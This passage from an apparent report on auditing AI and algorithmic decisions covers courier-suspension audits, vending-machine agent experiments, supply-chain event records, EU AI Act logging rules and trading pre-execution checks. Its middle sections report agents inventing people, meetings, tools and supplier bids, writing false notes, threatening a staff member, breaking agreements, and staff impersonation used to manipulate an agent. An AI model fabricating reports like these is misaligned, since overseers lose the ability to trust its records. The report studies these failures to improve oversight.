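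The software could have produced this result without using nationality. It might choose between a warning and a suspension by predicting future complaints from customer ratings, and some customers might give foreign couriers lower ratings. In that case the explanations would be true but incomplete. They would arguably fail the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard, since the rule about late deliveries was only part of the procedure actually applied. But only the other couriers' records would reveal the omission.

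To find such a pattern, an auditor needs records of the couriers who kept their accounts as well as the explanations. A list of suspensions alone would show 20 local and 50 foreign couriers, but not how many others had been just as late. The old blue sheets, which left out cancelled orders, had a similar flaw. The auditor also needs each courier's number of late deliveries, the version of the software, and some way to tell the groups apart. A platform may know a courier's nationality from a work permit, but it often has no good reason to store ethnic origin, and data protection law restricts its use. These restrictions are meant to protect couriers, but they can also make discrimination harder to detect.

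The number of records matters too. If only 10 couriers in each group had exceeded the limit, and the software had suspended 2 local and 5 foreign ones, the percentages would not change. But chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three, so a courier who compares notes with a few colleagues is unlikely to prove that the software treats the groups differently.

The auditor's table can't replace individual explanations, however. If the software had suspended foreign couriers at the same rates as local ones, it would have suspended 20 of the 100 instead of 50, so about 30 of the suspensions look unfair, but the table can't show which ones. Someone would have to examine each case to find out, for instance by rerunning the software without the customer ratings. Each courier would still need a reason specific enough to challenge.

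Couriers can do some of the auditor's work if they combine their data. The complaint behind Uber's 2026 fine came from a group of drivers, and PersonalData.io, a Swiss organisation, helped some of them request data about the decisions. The Amsterdam ruling on PDF files makes such data easier to compare. But people who have lost their accounts are the most likely to join such a group, so its data will tend to leave out couriers who were just as late but kept working. Usually only the platform has those couriers' records, and the outsider most likely to see them is an authority with the power to inspect the platform's databases.

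## AI agents that buy and move goods

In 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic had its model Claude choose suppliers, order stock and set prices for a small shop in its San Francisco office. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, built the system and restocked the shop. The two companies published the experiment's failures in unusual detail, including several that would not have been visible in the agent's own account.

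### A shop that lost money

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and was instructed to make a profit without letting its balance fall below zero. It could search the web, email suppliers, change prices and talk to customers on the messaging service Slack. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. Its emails to suppliers went only to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

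Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products but bad at making money from them. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them below cost, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Customers also persuaded it to give them discounts and free goods. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

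On 31 March 2025 Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Its notes then described a meeting that never took place, in which Anthropic's security team told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke.

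The false note matters more to an auditor than the claim about the blazer. Claudius relied on its notes to retain facts from day to day, so an invented supplier's price could have distorted its later orders, much as the altered headline did in the NVIDIA example.

### Procedures and a chief executive

The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and added machines in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). The stock system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. Claudius also had software for tracking customers, suppliers and orders, and could collect payment before ordering.

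One of the most effective changes, according to Anthropic, was requiring Claudius to research a product's price and delivery time before quoting either. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. It's unclear how much the procedure contributed on its own, because the model, tools and instructions all changed during this phase and staff grew tired of pressing for discounts. The procedure also helps auditors, because a program can detect when Claudius skipped it by finding quotes in the log with no search before them.

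Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop money too. A reviewer who tracked only discounts would have judged Cash a success. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Cash.

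The two agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. When an engineer proposed fixing a price for onions to be bought in January, Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The shop would owe the engineer the difference if the January price was higher, and the engineer would owe the shop if it was lower. Neither agent noticed that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and another employee stopped the deal. A log of the deal would have contained a price, terms and a genuine approval. An approval field therefore has to identify the approver, and an auditor should give little weight to approval by a second agent that runs on the same model as the first.

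### Which records exposed the false accounts

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines, run by agents on six different models, with total sales of more than $14,000. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit by then, even with regular help from staff. The report prints parts of their conversations, which add to the list of things that agents made up:

| What the agent reported | What contradicted it |
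|---|---|
| A conversation with Sarah at Andon Labs | Andon Labs, which had no such employee |
| A meeting with Anthropic's security team | Anthropic, which knew of no such meeting |
| A script that filled Amazon shopping carts | Andon Labs, which had built the agent's tools |
| A pricing team of four named people | The agent's reasoning, in which it picked the names |
| A safety inspection on 31 July 2025, with a link to the report | The agent's reasoning, which noted that it didn't have the file |
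| A customer's $1,000 investment, described as a "major cash injection" | The chat log, in which the customer paid with store credit |

The investment came from a promotion in which an agent sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for a thousand of these, or $50,000 of credit for $1,000. The agent agreed, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. The shop received no cash and owed him nearly $49,000 in goods.

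The written reasoning was decisive in two of the six cases, both involving gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. In one, the agent wrote "we cannot guarantee it's real. But it's fine" before it sent the link to the inspection report. The agent with the imaginary Amazon script ran on GPT-5, and its published messages contain no such admission. Its answers would have misled an auditor who took detail as a sign of truth, because it added technical detail each time an employee questioned it. It eventually gave the script's name, its inputs and a 15-minute expiry time for its links.

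Andon Labs also used other models to monitor the agents. To save money, it showed these monitors only a short window of messages at a time, often too few to check whether a statement was true. It then had a reasoning model periodically review much longer stretches of the history. This helps when the agent's own log contains the contradicting evidence, as with the store credit, but not in Sarah's case, because only Andon Labs' staff could say who worked there.

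### From a vending machine to a store and a café

Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses, in which a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and logistics. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson now doubts that people could do much better than the vending machine agent, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. This is the company's own assessment, and the evidence from its other projects is less favorable. When about 25 Fortune journalists asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference, it lost track of several orders and noted that it had bought items when it hadn't. It ordered everything the night before, and the goods arrived just in time.

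In Stockholm, an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages a café with human baristas. AP (2026) reported that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales between mid-April and some point in May, but had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Mona placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) quotes Andon Labs's account of Mona buying 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. A program could find the ten orders in an ordinary purchase log, but it would also need a record of the café's equipment to recognise the eggs as a mistake.

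Ryan reports for RetailWire that the San Francisco store Andon Market had a budget of $100,000 and an agent called Luna with a corporate card. Thirteen days after the opening, Luna's published account, *On Running a Real Business*, reported growing revenue. In August 2026, OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, reported significant losses but gave no figure. Both reports may be true, since a shop's revenue can grow while it loses money, so an auditor would also need to see the costs.

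Poor results prompt someone to look at an agent's records, but profitable deception may not. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that, in a simulated year of running vending machines, the model reached a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. The result doesn't establish how the model would behave in a real company. But nearly all the deception that Andon Labs had found in 2025 was meant to please customers, and much of the agents' generosity showed up as a loss, whereas an invented bid that wins a lower price shows up as a saving.

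### What "why" means in a pallet's record

Companies that move goods already keep machine-readable records that could expose some of these failures. Many use EPCIS, a standard from GS1, the organisation that also sets the standards for retail barcodes. The current version dates from 2022 and is also an international standard, ISO/IEC's *EPC Information Services (EPCIS)* (2024). EPCIS describes each event by what, when, where, why and how. An event for an invented pallet of frozen shrimp might look like this, with field names from Walmart's *EPCIS 2.0 Events* and simplified entries:

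| Dimension | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| What | `epcList` | Pallet 106141412345678908 |
| When | `eventTime` | 12 June 2026, 08:30 |
| Where | `readPoint` | Supplier's warehouse, dock door 3 |
| Why | `bizStep` | `shipping` |
| Why | `disposition` | `in_transit` |
| Why | `bizTransactionList` | Purchase order PO1234, bill of lading BL77 |
| Why | `sourceList` and `destinationList` | From the supplier to the retailer |
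| How | `sensorElementList` | −19 °C |

A bill of lading is the carrier's receipt for the goods. The "how" dimension holds sensor readings, such as temperature.

The "why" in an EPCIS event explains why the event was recorded. GS1's *Core Business Vocabulary (CBV) Standard* (2022) defines the business step as the activity that "caused the event to be captured", so the entry `shipping` means the record was made because a pallet was leaving the warehouse. It doesn't explain why the retailer bought shrimp from this supplier or sent it by this route. In the terms used here, EPCIS produces an event log, and its "why" is neither a decision trace nor a stated reason.

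The event contains the purchase order number but not the order itself, so an auditor has to get the order from the retailer or the supplier. The order shows what the retailer bought and at what price, but not which other suppliers its agent considered.

### Judging a choice of supplier or route

Suppose the retailer's agent paid $9,400 for the shrimp, although another supplier had offered the same quantity for $8,900. This may have been a waste of $500, or the cheaper supplier may have been unable to deliver on time. To find out, an auditor would need several things that the pallet's record lacks:

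| Addition | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Every quote, as the supplier sent it | Whether the agent compared real offers |
| The delivery date, temperature limit and list of approved suppliers at the time | Whether the cheaper offer qualified |
| The rule for ranking offers, with its version | Whether the agent followed its instructions |
| The agent, its model version and whoever approved the order | Who was responsible |

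The record needs the original quotes because an agent's summary could include an invented bid. If the summary lists an offer of $8,900, the auditor can ask the supplier whether it made that offer. When an agent chooses a route, the record also needs the prices, travel times and free space at that moment.

EPCIS allows custom fields, so the retailer could add a reference to a decision trace and keep the trace in its own system, where suppliers couldn't see one another's prices. But other companies' software can't interpret the field unless the companies agree on its meaning beforehand. EPCIS has no standard field for a party's role in an event, according to a technical mapping by the UN Transparency Protocol (UNTP). The pallet's record has a place for the companies that own or hold the goods, but no standard place for the agent that booked the transport.

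### One pallet, three companies

Even a perfect decision trace at the retailer covers only part of the journey. The supplier, the carrier and the retailer each record what happens at their own sites, and the shared numbers connect their records:

| Company | Event | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Packs 40 cases onto a pallet | Case numbers, pallet number |
| Supplier | Ships the pallet | Pallet number, purchase order, bill of lading |
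| Carrier | Collects the pallet | Pallet number, bill of lading |
| Retailer | Receives the pallet | Pallet number, purchase order |
| Retailer | Unpacks the cases | Pallet number, case numbers |

This resembles the "daisy chain" in US order records, and it fails in similar ways. If the carrier moves the cases to a new pallet without recording the change, the records don't show where the cases on the old pallet went or where those on the new one came from. Walmart therefore wants pallets that pass between companies to carry an SSCC, an 18-digit shipping number, and not just one company's internal number. It also forbids reusing a pallet number for at least a year. After that, a search by number alone may return two different pallets, so an investigator looking at old shipments also needs the dates.

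Unlike the US order records, EPCIS data needn't go to a central database. GS1's *EPCIS and CBV Implementation Guideline* (2023) also allows companies to send their events to one another or to answer queries. If they answer queries, an auditor may have to ask every company in the chain, and in a large supply chain the companies may change from one shipment to the next.

An advantage of this division is that no single company writes the whole record. If the supplier reports shipping 40 cases and the retailer reports receiving 38, investigators know roughly where to look. The same comparison could have exposed Vendo's false notes, since no supplier had an order for the items. A missing event is weaker evidence than a conflicting one, because someone may have forgotten to scan the pallet.

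### When one company's agent hires another's

Shared pallet numbers connect the movements of goods, but not the instructions behind them. In the freight-rebooking example, the whole chain of responsibility lay within one manufacturer. Suppose instead that the retailer's agent asks a freight company's agent to deliver the shrimp by Friday, at −18 °C or below, for at most $1,200. The freight agent hires a carrier and passes on the deadline and the price limit, but not the temperature. The shrimp arrives on Friday, but at −5 °C.

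In this case, every EPCIS event may be correct, including the temperature reading, and nobody may have altered a log. The retailer can show that its agent specified the temperature, and the carrier can show that it never received that requirement. The freight company, which is at fault, has the least reason to hand over its records.

An auditor can still locate the fault if both instructions carry the same task number. The retailer's copy of what it sent and the carrier's copy of what it received are enough to show that the temperature requirement was lost in between. Without a shared number, the freight company could argue that the carrier's instructions belonged to another job. To learn why the freight company's agent dropped the requirement, the auditor would need that agent's records.

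The carrier also has to know whether the agent that hires it is allowed to spend the freight company's money. This kind of check failed at Andon Labs, where the Slack connection showed agents only a user's name. Some people copied an employee's profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person still had to approve the final purchase.

Unique company numbers would prevent a simple mix-up of names, but they don't show what an agent is allowed to do. To show this, the freight company could issue a signed authorisation that names the agent, the task and the spending limit, and the carrier could keep a copy with the booking. If the agent later agreed to pay $3,000 under a $1,200 limit, the auditor could see that it had exceeded its authority and that the carrier could have known.

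## The EU AI Act's logging duty and draft record formats for agents

The freight company and the carrier can agree by contract which records to keep, but EU law also requires records for some AI systems. The main duties in the AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Annex I lists laws on products such as lifts, medical devices and cars, and an AI system that helps keep such a product safe can also be high-risk. The duties fall mainly on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

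### What Articles 12, 19 and 26 require

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it after sale and in daily use.

The Act lists log fields for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. A delivery platform has no such list. Article 12 doesn't mention reasons, a machine-readable format or protection against alteration, so in this report's terms it requires an event log but not a decision trace.

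Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documents that financial law already requires. Deployers must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it may present a risk, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

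Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep only the logs "under their control", which could leave gaps. A company that runs one of an agent's tools may hold some of the agent's records, but these articles don't bind it if it is neither provider nor deployer. Article 25 requires the provider to agree in writing with most such suppliers on information and technical access, and a careful provider would use that agreement to get access to the logs.

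Six months is also short for some audits, since the Platform Work Directive allows up to two years between evaluations.

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must, on request, explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*.

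Like the Platform Work Directive, Article 86 covers decisions a person made with a system's help. But it covers only the uses in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, and applies only where no other EU law gives the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right.

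The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, wants explanations to let people challenge decisions effectively (*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026). The duty to explain the main elements of a decision should therefore require more than a message that software flagged an account and a manager confirmed the suspension.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

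The logging duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The official text on EUR-Lex sets the new dates:

| Systems | Articles 12, 19 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
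| Products covered by Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other high-risk systems on the market before these dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly. A platform that starts using new dispatch software in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without Article 12 logs. It isn't clear whether replacing the language model inside an agent counts as a significant change. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding old systems, but it also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline.

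Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the EU did not postpone, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also extends to their deployers. A courier who relies on Article 86 today will probably face the objection that the platform's software doesn't legally count as high-risk yet.

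### Which trading, driving and logistics systems the Act covers

| System | Place in the Act | Does Article 12 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Share-trading agent | Not listed | No |
| Car with an automated driving system | Annex I, Section B | Not directly |
| App that assigns deliveries by couriers' past behaviour | Annex III, worker management | From December 2027 |
| Software that controls traffic lights | Annex III, critical infrastructure | From December 2027, if it is a safety component |
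| Warehouse robot with an AI safety function | Annex I, Section B | Through machinery law, by August 2028 |
| Agent that buys stock or books freight | Not listed | No |

Annex III does not list algorithmic trading. Its financial entries cover credit checks on individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance. The Act would not require logging for a trading agent like the one that acted on the merger tip, though the MiFID II rules on orders and algorithms would still apply to its firm.

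The EU's approval laws for cars are listed in Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products covered by that section, and Articles 12, 19 and 26 are not among them. However, when the Commission writes detailed rules under the vehicle laws, it must take into account the Act's technical requirements, which include Article 12 but not the duties to keep logs in Articles 19 and 26. The UN rule on the DSSAD is far more specific than the Act about what a car has to record.

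In logistics, whether software counts as high-risk depends on what it does. Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* covers systems that evaluate workers or allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". Software that gives each order to the nearest free courier may not be covered if it uses only location, but it is covered if it also favours couriers who rarely refuse orders.

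The critical infrastructure category covers road traffic systems only if they serve as safety components, according to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*. The 2026 amendments exclude software that serves only efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A program that picks the fastest route for a lorry would normally be exempt, but one that controls the traffic lights at a busy junction probably would not.

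The amendments also moved machinery, including warehouse robots, to Section B. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028. The list it must follow includes the provider's duty to keep logs but omits Article 26. The robot's maker will therefore probably have to keep logs, but the warehouse may not have to.

It is still unsettled whether some borderline systems count as high-risk. The Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

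Financial and vehicle regulators set the main record-keeping requirements for trading and driving. For worker management, the Act creates the logging duty, but standards bodies will largely decide how to meet it, because EU law presumes that a company complies if it follows a formally recognised European standard. A company whose agent buys stock or books freight mostly decides for itself what to record.

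### Four attempts to fill in the detail

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, written with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, makes auditability one of its ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, while it runs and afterwards. Developers are responsible for building the logging, deployers for adapting it to their use and protecting it, and whoever coordinates several agents for keeping their records consistent.

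The Consensus also says regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. This overstates the AI Act's requirements, since Article 12 explicitly requires only that logging be automatic. Several groups are working on formats that could provide the other two properties.

**ISO/IEC 24970** is an international standard for AI system logging that is still in preparation. According to its public summary, it will provide common requirements and an information model for logged events. The summary doesn't specify the fields, the timing, the treatment of reasoning or the protection against alteration. The developer blog post *EU AI Act Article 12 takes effect August 2* (2026) reports that no ISO standard for this kind of logging was final in May 2026. A finished ISO standard would still not create the presumption of compliance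 until the EU formally recognised a European version.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is a draft that one person submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it is not a standard. Its "Standards Track" label only indicates the status Sharif hopes it will reach. The draft expires on 19 February 2027.

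The draft also wrongly gives August 2026 as the date when the AI Act applies in full, although the EU had published the postponement almost four weeks earlier. It wrongly states that Article 12 requires logs to follow recognised standards.

**OpenTelemetry** is a widely used open-source toolkit for tracing requests through software. Its basic record, a span, covers one operation from start to finish. Its conventions for generative AI define names for the details of a model call, an agent's run or a tool call. The conventions still had development status in early 2026, so the names could change.

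**FINOS**, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, publishes voluntary controls for financial firms. One of these, *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, has four tiers of record-keeping. Tier 0 keeps almost nothing beyond basic security logs and is for low-stakes uses where a data leak is the greater danger. A firm that chooses it should still write down why. Tier 1 records inputs, tool calls and outcomes. Tier 2 adds reasoning, and Tier 3 adds full context and cryptographic protection.

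Apart from the ISO standard, these are specific enough to compare:

| | Agent Audit Trail | OpenTelemetry | FINOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Individual IETF draft | Open-source conventions in development | Voluntary guidance |
| Required fields | Twelve, including the agent, its version, the time, the action and the outcome | The operation and the model's provider, plus others in some cases | No fixed fields, with content that depends on the tier |
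| Before or after the action | Both, for high-risk systems that act on the outside world | Usually after | Reasoning before each tool call, from Tier 2 |
| Reasoning | An optional hash, without the text | Optional text | Text, from Tier 2 |
| Protection against alteration | Hash chain, with optional signatures | None built in | Hash chains or similar, at Tier 3 |

Sharif's most useful idea is a field for whether the software wrote a record before, during or after the action. If the freight agent logs an approval check only after booking the pumps, the log can't prove that the check came first. Under the draft, a high-risk system must write one record of the authorisation before the booking and another of the result afterwards.

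An agent that keeps its own log could still write both records afterwards and label the first one "before". Sharif recommends an independent recorder and time stamps from an outside service for agents at higher trust levels, but doesn't require either.

OpenTelemetry's weakness as evidence is different, because many companies keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A 10% sample is often enough to find out why an app is slow, but a suspicious booking has a 90% chance of being missing from it.

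FINOS warns that some model providers hide part of the reasoning, so firms that use their models can't fully reach Tier 3. Logging the reasoning before a tool call prevents the agent from making up a reason afterwards, but it doesn't guarantee that the logged reasoning is what led to the call.

FINOS also holds that Tiers 0 and 1 fall short of Article 12 for high-risk systems. This is clearly right for Tier 0 but seems too strict for Tier 1, because Article 12 requires a record of events, not of reasons. A firm could still have good grounds to choose a higher tier, but the Act doesn't seem to require one.

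Unless it adds the missing fields itself, a company could follow any of these three formats and still have a log that doesn't show whether it followed the rule that freight bookings over 5,000 euros need prior approval. Agent Audit Trail would store the price only as part of a hash, and it has no dedicated field for a manager's approval. OpenTelemetry would include the price only if someone had switched on the recording of tool arguments, and it has no standard approval field either. FINOS expects firms to document human approvals, but each firm chooses its own field names.

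### One common format or one for each sector?

Sharif argues for a single format because each vendor now logs in its own way. An auditor can't easily compare two agents if the same field is called `approved_by` in one log and `authoriser` in the other. Agents also work across industries. The order for frozen shrimp involved a retailer, a freight company and a carrier, and an auditor would take longer to find the missing temperature if they had to learn three formats.

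The argument for sector formats is that industries' requirements differ too much for a single format. Agent Audit Trail recommends time stamps in milliseconds, while the fastest European trading firms must keep their clocks accurate to a tenth of a millisecond. Agent Audit Trail also requires validators to reject any record over 256 kilobytes, and 14 seconds of video from six car cameras would be about 200 times that size. A format with fields for every industry's data would be mostly empty when used in any one of them. Exchanges have also spent years building systems around FIX, as retailers have around EPCIS, and they have little reason to replace those systems.

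A small set of common fields, linked to each sector's own records, would probably work best. These fields could identify the agent and its version, the company it acted for, the time, the task and the previous record. Data such as the price, the camera images or the pallet's temperature would stay in the sector's own format. This would be enough to follow an instruction from one company to the next, and each industry would have to change much less than if it adopted a complete new format.

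The main difficulty is that every company must use the same task number in the common part of the record. In US order records, one mistyped identifier can break a chain. Exchanges and brokers have a regulator that makes them fix such errors, but most companies whose agents hire one another do not.

### Full records and data protection

The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it, even if an auditor would like to keep everything. The AI Act leaves those rules in place. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for keeping logs. To keep them longer, a company needs its own justification, such as an open dispute or a longer retention period in another law. Data protection law can also override the six-month minimum.

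Agents make this harder because they may read far more than a task requires. In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, listed risks including agents that process more personal information than necessary and companies that define an agent's purpose too broadly. If an agent reads a customer's whole inbox to find one delivery address, a full trace will keep a second copy of the inbox.

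Sharif's answer is to store hashes instead of the data. The draft states that nobody can reverse them, but when there are few possible values, someone can find the original by trying them all. Suppose someone knows every detail of the pumps' booking except the price, and knows that it was a whole number of euros below 10,000. A computer can hash all 10,000 possibilities and find the match in well under a second. The draft acknowledges that hashed records may contain personal data. A hash does keep a long piece of reasoning private, because nobody could guess the text, but an auditor can use the hash only to check a copy that the company kept elsewhere.

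Deletion also breaks hash chains. Under Sharif's draft, the company replaces the deleted record with a marker that gives the reason for deletion and the old record's hash, so that software can accept the break. Someone who wanted to hide an unapproved booking could replace its record in the same way and cite a privacy request. An auditor would see that a record was gone, but would need the privacy request itself to check the reason.

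Testing for discrimination requires some of the most sensitive data, such as ethnic origin. A new Article 4a in the AI Act lets companies, including deployers, process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A delivery platform could therefore check whether its software suspends couriers from some ethnic groups more often, though Article 4a doesn't oblige it to. The platform must not pass the data to other parties and must delete it once it has corrected the bias, so a union or an outside researcher would find it hard to repeat the test.

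Authorities have somewhat better access. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights can request documentation in machine-readable form through the authority that supervises the AI system. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's AI Office can also order a company to retain all the data the Office considers necessary to check compliance. With some exceptions, the Office's powers cover agents whose developer also made the underlying model, and AI in very large online platforms. Such an order helps only if it comes before the company deletes the data.

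Companies can reduce the conflict by keeping different parts of a record for different lengths of time. The price, the approval and the version of the rule contain little personal data, so a company can usually justify keeping them for years. It could delete full messages and reasoning much sooner, and stop the deletion as soon as someone complains. The shorter period should be longer than the time people have to complain, or a courier who meets the deadline may find the evidence has already been deleted.

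## How much can be checked before an action takes effect

Records help a company explain a loss after it happens, but a program can sometimes use the same data to prevent the loss if it acts in time. A pre-execution check is an automated test that an action must pass before it takes effect. How thorough the check can be depends largely on how long the action can wait.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

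Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. For about 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012, its software traded shares that nobody had ordered, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

On 27 July, Knight had begun installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

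Power Peg had originally stopped sending orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that tracked this to another part of the code and didn't retest Power Peg. So when orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server, it kept trading after they were filled. This turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others.

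Knight had several warnings and a limit that could have helped:

| What Knight had | Why it didn't stop the trading |
|---|---|
| 97 automated emails between 8:01 and 9:30 a.m., before the market opened, with the error "Power Peg disabled" | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them |
| A part of the order system that registered when customers' orders were complete | It didn't pass this information to SMARS |
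| A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected | No software blocked orders when the account exceeded it |
| A risk screen on which senior staff saw the positions growing | It didn't show the limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy |

The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. If the $2 million limit had blocked new orders, it would probably have stopped the trading within about a second. Instead, Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router kept sending orders. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

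The emails identified the problem almost an hour and a half before the market opened, but no program acted on them and nobody was responsible for reading them. The SEC concluded that checking the installation a second time could also have prevented the loss. That check would have taken the least effort, and Knight had several days to do it.

Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

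### Limits, alerts and order cancellation

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), already applied to Knight in 2012. It requires a broker's controls to be reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed its credit or capital limits, have an erroneous price or size, or look like duplicates. Knight's risk screen could not do this because it only displayed trades after they had happened. The Consolidated Audit Trail couldn't have helped either, because it receives its reports the next day.

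The EU's RTS 6 is more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), its official text, sets out these controls, among others:

| When | What the firm must have |
|---|---|
| Before each order | Limits on its price, value and size, and on the number of messages the firm sends |
| After a set number of repeated executions | A control that disables the trading system until a designated employee turns it back on |
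| Within five seconds of a relevant event | An alert to help staff identify unexpected trading |
| In an emergency | A way to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |

Five seconds is a long time for a trading program. At Knight's average rate, the software would have made about 7,400 trades in that time, eventually costing the company about $850,000. Staff would then have needed more time to understand the alert and cancel the orders. Cancelling orders doesn't reverse trades that have already gone through, so Knight would still have had to sell the shares it had bought.

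ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, gives guidance on pre-trade controls in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader can't override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader but let them proceed. Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones. The limits apply whatever kind of software proposed the trade, and ESMA expects firms to consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals when setting the limits.

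A mistake at Citigroup's London broker on 2 May 2022 shows how differently hard and soft blocks can perform. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of shares typed the amount into the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode all the soft ones. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* reports that 65 of the 711 warnings were hard blocks.

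The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order, and later controls stopped or suspended much of the rest. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, 14 minutes after placing it. Several European share indices briefly fell. One monitoring team emailed colleagues about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had dealt with it. The FCA found that there was no hard block to reject the whole order, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million.

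### How fast and how accurate is Aegis?

Software can check a share order by comparing its price and size with a limit. An LLM agent's actions are more varied and may include running a database query or sending an email, so a check often has to examine text. Aegis, the tool that Nian and colleagues describe in *Auditable Agents*, holds each tool call while it scans the contents for signs of risk and applies the company's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or passes it to a person.

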